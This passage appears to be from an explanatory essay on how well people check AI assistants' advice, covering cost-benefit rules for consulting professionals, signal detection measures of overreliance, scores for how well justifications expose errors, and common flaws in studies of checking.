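A professional is worth paying for when the expected saving exceeds the fee. Let q be the chance that the assistant's advice is still wrong after her own checks, h the chance that the professional's advice is wrong, L the loss from acting on wrong advice, and F the fee. She should pay when

(q − h) × L > F.

Suppose q is 20%, h is 5% and an hour with a lawyer costs £200. The fee is worth paying once L is above about £1,330. For the £600 deposit, the lawyer would save her £90 on average, which is less than the fee, so she should manage without one. For a redundancy agreement worth £20,000, the average saving is £3,000. Many losses don't have a price, and she can't use this comparison to decide whether to risk permanent damage to her health.

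If she brings the lawyer her list of facts and the official rule, they can also start the hour with the question she couldn't answer herself. Some human advice is free. A pharmacist at the counter can answer the question about the tablet, and in Britain the charity Citizens Advice helps with benefits, housing and employment.

When she sees a professional, she should describe her situation before repeating the assistant's conclusion, which may otherwise influence the professional's opinion. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a field experiment in which a hospital in Sichuan gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. It raises the concern that patients may arrive with advice that favours tests over medicines, because developers train assistants to be cautious about medication.

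Professionals make mistakes too. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, reviewers marked 17% of experts' answers to questions about weight-loss surgery as incorrect, compared with 5% of chatbots' answers. They rated as potentially harmful or misleading about 10% of the experts' answers and 3% of the chatbots'. Reviewers could mark an answer incorrect for leaving out key information, which favours chatbots because they usually write more. But *Human vs. artificial intelligence* found that physicians outperformed ChatGPT in advising on real questions about medicines. The evaluators recognised nearly every chatbot answer as AI-written, so their opinions of AI may have affected their ratings.

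Many people can't afford a lawyer or have to wait weeks for a doctor. Their alternatives to an assistant are a web search, a friend's opinion or doing nothing. In Bean and colleagues' study, the control group, who used their ordinary methods, did at least as well as people who used an assistant. But those methods require some idea of what to search for. A tenant who would otherwise ignore an eviction notice has much to gain from learning from an assistant that there is a deadline and that she may have a defence, even if the answer contains some errors.

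Suppose doing nothing would cost her £2,000, and that following unchecked advice would prevent the whole loss 60% of the time, make no difference 30% of the time, and add £1,000 to it 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, but with them the advice cuts her average loss from £2,000 to £900, so she should take it. If the bad outcome were losing her home, worth £20,000 to her, on top of the original loss, the average would rise to £2,800, and she would do better not to act on the advice until she could get help.

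For someone without an expert to ask, an assistant's advice is safest when it leads to a step she can reverse, such as asking for a decision in writing, applying for a benefit or making an appointment. If the assistant wrongly suggests applying for a benefit, she loses an evening, provided she fills in the form truthfully. If it wrongly says she doesn't qualify, she may lose the money for years, so a "no" is worth checking on the official page even if she wouldn't check a "yes".

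## Measuring whether checking works

The traveller can't tell from experience how well she checks, because she never hears about most of the errors she misses. Researchers can measure how well people check by showing them a mix of answers already known to be right or wrong, asking which ones they accept, and scoring the right and wrong answers separately.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes a simple way to measure this. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to problems from a hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers included four right answers and four wrong ones, because people who trust every answer look like good judges when nearly all the answers are right. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but could rarely solve the problem themselves. They earned 25 cents for each correct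 judgement.

### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. One user accepts them all. Another checks them, and she accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. The last two columns show the same users with a better assistant. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | 80 right: accepts all | 80 right: checks | 95 right: accepts all | 95 right: checks |
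|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80 | 72 | 95 | 85.5 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 84 | 95 | 88.5 |
| Overreliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 100% | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| Underreliance (share of right answers rejected) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Checking adds four correct decisions with the first assistant but loses six or seven with the second. The checker is equally skilled in both cases, but with the second assistant she has fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. For this checker, checking reduces the number of correct decisions once the assistant is right more than about 86% of the time.

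That doesn't make checking pointless, because the two mistakes rarely cost the same. Let a be the share of answers that are right, and let L and R again be the losses from a missed error and a needless rejection. By the earlier rule, and leaving aside the time it takes, checking pays for her when

0.6 × (1 − a) × L > 0.1 × a × R.

If 80% of answers are right, checking is worthwhile only when L is more than two-thirds of R. At 95%, L has to be more than about three times R, and at 99%, more than 16 times. In the visa example L was 30 times R, so this checker should look up visa rules even if the assistant is right 99% of the time. For the restaurant's hours L was only twice R, so she should stop checking well before the assistant reaches 95%. As models improve, errors have to be increasingly more harmful than needless rejections for checking to be worthwhile.

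Some studies report only whether people decide better with an assistant than without one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes this approach as bypassing overreliance and underreliance. A single accuracy figure can't show whether people relied on the assistant too much or too little.

### Skill or caution

Someone who rejects 60% of all answers at random also catches 12 of the 20 errors, but she throws out 48 right answers as well. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of work on radar, has a measure that separates skill from this kind of caution:

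d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted).

The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(0.9) is 1.28 because 90% of the curve lies below a point 1.28 standard deviations above the middle. The checker in the table accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, so her d′ is z(0.9) − z(0.4) = 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.5. The random rejecter accepts 40% of each, so her d′ is zero.

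Suppose the checker becomes more suspicious but no more skilled. She might now accept 75% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which still gives a d′ of about 1.5. She would catch 16 errors instead of 12, but she would also reject 20 right answers instead of 8. A study that counted only the errors caught would report that she had improved.

Some experiments' results look different by this measure. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* concludes that only the dual explanation, which argues both for and against an answer, really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But its percentages give a d′ of 0.54 for the dual explanation and 0.57 for the model's written-out reasoning, compared with 0.16 for the answer alone. People who saw the reasoning were about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones as people who saw the dual explanation, but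 they accepted more answers, both right and wrong. Each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so even the gap between 0.16 and 0.57 could be due to chance.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, people who saw a model's explanation accepted far more wrong entries than people who had the full article, yet d′ was about 1.8 with the explanation and 2.0 with the article. The explanation seems to have made people much more willing to accept entries but only slightly worse at telling right ones from wrong ones. People who are too willing to accept answers may need only a reason to be stricter, rather than the better evidence needed by people who can't tell the answers apart.

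Greater caution can also make people less accurate. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting faked videos. When the AI disagreed with people's own view, they adopted its advice 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, which gives a d′ of roughly 0.4. The AI was right in 77% of all cases, so these people would have done better to trust it more. Accuracy was about 4.5 percentage points higher when a person and the AI decided separately and a second person settled disagreements. This method suits newcomers poorly because it depends on people who can judge the question unaided.

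Studies of the game *Bad News* show how researchers can mistake caution for skill. Players learn the tricks of misinformation by using them, and early studies found that they rated fake headlines as less reliable afterwards. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a reanalysis of those studies. In all but two cases, players had become more suspicious of news in general but no better at telling true from false.

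One of the exceptions was a study of 1,002 people in India, who all saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it. They may have improved only because the second set was easier. When Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the sets for about half of them, the improvement disappeared.

### Justifications that expose errors

A good justification should make a right answer easier to accept and a wrong one easier to reject. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this quality error verifiability and propose a score for it. Raters judge each answer without its justification, which sorts the answers into four groups: wrong answers they accepted, wrong answers they rejected, right answers they rejected and right answers they accepted. Raters then judge the answers with the justification. The score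 is the average share of correct judgements across the four groups:

v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) ÷ 4.

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. A rater who accepts every answer also scores 0.5, however accurate the model is, because she is right about both groups of correct answers and wrong about both groups of incorrect ones. Sorting by the first verdict keeps answers that a rater could judge without help from dominating the result.

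Here are the results for two models on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

| Judged correctly with the justification | Tulu 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that raters had accepted without it | 51% | 7% |
| Wrong answers that raters had rejected without it | 77% | 26% |
| Right answers that raters had rejected without it | 90% | 95% |
| Right answers that raters had accepted without it | 98% | 99% |
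| Score | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Model's own accuracy | 88% | 96% |

When raters saw DeepSeek-V3's justifications, they accepted about three-quarters of the wrong answers they had rejected when they saw only the answer. Across seven models and five tests, the more accurate models tended to score lower on this measure. Exceptions included Llama 4 Maverick, which had the highest score on a harder maths test despite answering 90% of it correctly.

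One explanation is that stronger models write more convincing errors. Another is that stronger models make errors only on the hardest problems, where a rater would struggle with any justification. The second is quite plausible because the raters were three small models.

Zhu and colleagues also followed two small models through their training and concluded that the score stayed roughly flat. Their figures are somewhat more favourable, since the finished models scored 0.05 to 0.13 higher than the raw ones in all eight comparisons. But nearly all of the gain came from raters becoming better at confirming right answers. They became hardly any better at catching errors, and on Tulu's maths answers they became worse. Part of that decline came when developers trained Tulu to give the kinds of reply that people or other raters prefer. At that step, the share of initially accepted errors that raters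 caught on GSM8K fell from 72% to 60%.

Several attempts to improve justifications failed. Rewriting them as numbered steps, in formal language or in simpler language had mixed effects, and all three rewrites lowered the score on GSM8K. Making only the least confident answers sound unsure worked no better than making every answer sound unsure. Picking one of several justifications by its length or by the model's confidence didn't reliably help either.

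Two methods did work. In the first, a model compares an answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrites the justification to point out possible mistakes. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 in all six maths comparisons, but not consistently on factual questions. In the second, a stronger model judges each claim in the justification, and a note appears beside any claim it considers wrong or can't verify. This raised the score by 0.03 to 0.09 in all six comparisons on factual questions. Both methods add information that the original justification lacked. For example, a note might reveal that a museum on an itinerary is shut on Monday, which tidying the itinerary wouldn't do.

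These gains are small given how noisy the measure is. Tulu's score on GSM8K varies across the paper's tables (0.76, 0.79 and 0.84), although comparisons within one table are more reliable than that spread suggests.

The human evidence is thinner. Nineteen undergraduates judged maths answers correctly 83.6% of the time without a justification and 80.9% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their agreement with the model raters was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That seems moderate, though Zhu and colleagues call it high. The students had to pass a maths test to take part, and they didn't try either of the successful methods, so nobody knows whether those methods would help a newcomer.

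### Faults that make studies mislead

A reader can often spot a weak study of checking from its description.

| Fault | Sign |
|---|---|
| Too few wrong answers | An accuracy figure with no count of the errors people could have caught |
| Researchers tell participants to look for errors | The task is to rate accuracy, not to plan a trip or choose a medicine |
| Stated intentions stand in for behaviour | Ratings of trust or willingness to check, with no record of what people did |
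| No time cost | Accuracy without minutes |
| A student sample | Participants from one university, often taking part for course credit |
| Models since replaced | An old version, or just "ChatGPT" with no version or date |

If people catch 12 of 20 errors, the true rate at which they catch errors could plausibly be from about 40% to 80%. The study of answers about Alzheimer's disease included only two wrong answers.

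Making half the answers wrong solves this problem but creates another, because people find common things more easily than rare ones. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports on students who sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones, and they missed a smaller share as cancerous cells became more common. If judging answers is similar, experiments in which half the answers are wrong overstate the share of errors people would catch from an assistant that is usually right.

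Asking people to rate accuracy, as Nahar and colleagues did in their search experiment, probably also makes them more alert. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, point out that people who consult an assistant are usually trying to get something done, not testing whether it is right. Assigning people questions may make them less alert, since they might put more effort into questions of their own. Both *ChatBench* (2025) and *Can You Tell Me?* (2026) acknowledge this limitation of their designs.

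Telling participants the right answer after each question can also distort the results, because people seldom get such feedback outside a study. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who got no feedback resisted some of a bad assistant's false claims, but at the end they trusted it as much as other participants trusted a good assistant.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it, and acting on it, which studies often conflate. All 18 studies in their table examined whether people relied on the AI, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. The Barcelona itinerary experiments measured what students intended to do. Villavicencio and colleagues found that many participants failed to find and correct the errors, even though they said they were willing to check and the logs showed that they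 were.

Records of behaviour can also mislead. If someone already believed that the museum opens on Monday, her agreement with the assistant doesn't show that she relied on it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes this limit. Researchers can ask for her own answer before she sees the assistant's, but the question may make her think harder than she otherwise would.

A measure that leaves out time can make a poor method look good. If each check in the worked example takes five minutes, the checker spends more than eight hours on 100 answers to gain four more correct decisions.

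Student samples are a problem mainly because students are used to tests and computers, not because they are novices. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people's use of AI advice, 20 of which used novices. The field lacks comparisons with experts doing the same tasks.

Studies of AI also age quickly. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies and found that the newest model in each was typically 281 days old when the study appeared, or 395 days in journal articles. Only seven studies identified the exact version of a model. Iacono picked the studies for variety, so the figures may not hold for the whole field. He argues that findings about people can outlast findings about what a model can do. For example, people may still tend to accept a fluent explanation even though the share of wrong answers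 in an old study is out of date.

### What a sound study would include

Researchers could recruit people who face a real decision, such as planning a trip or disputing a deposit, and let each choose questions that matter to them from a list. Some participants should be newcomers to the subject and some experts. Participants would use a current assistant with web search, and the researchers would record its exact version, its settings and the dates.

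To measure whether checking works, researchers would give participants a task to finish without telling them to look for errors. They would randomly assign participants either to use the assistant as they pleased or to learn a particular checking method, such as reading about a source before trusting it. With consent, software would record the pages participants opened, the time they spent and their final decisions. The errors should be ones that assistants actually make, and the researchers should confirm every right and wrong answer against official sources. Afterwards, they should tell participants which answers were false.

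The results should include the number of right and wrong answers, the share of each that people accepted, d′ and the minutes people spent checking. Readers could then decide for themselves how much each kind of error and the time spent matter.

The error rate largely determines how many people a study of checking methods needs. If one method catches 50% of errors and another catches 60%, each group needs to see about 390 errors for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each person sees 20 answers and half are wrong, that takes about 40 people per group, or somewhat more because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If only 5% are wrong, as might happen with a good assistant, each person sees one error on average and each group needs about 390 people. A good compromise would be a large study at a realistic error rate, with a smaller group who see many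 more errors, to measure how much the higher error rate changes people's behaviour.

When a new model comes out, researchers could repeat the part of a study whose results are most likely to change. Only three of the 40 studies in Iacono's audit had clearly done this.
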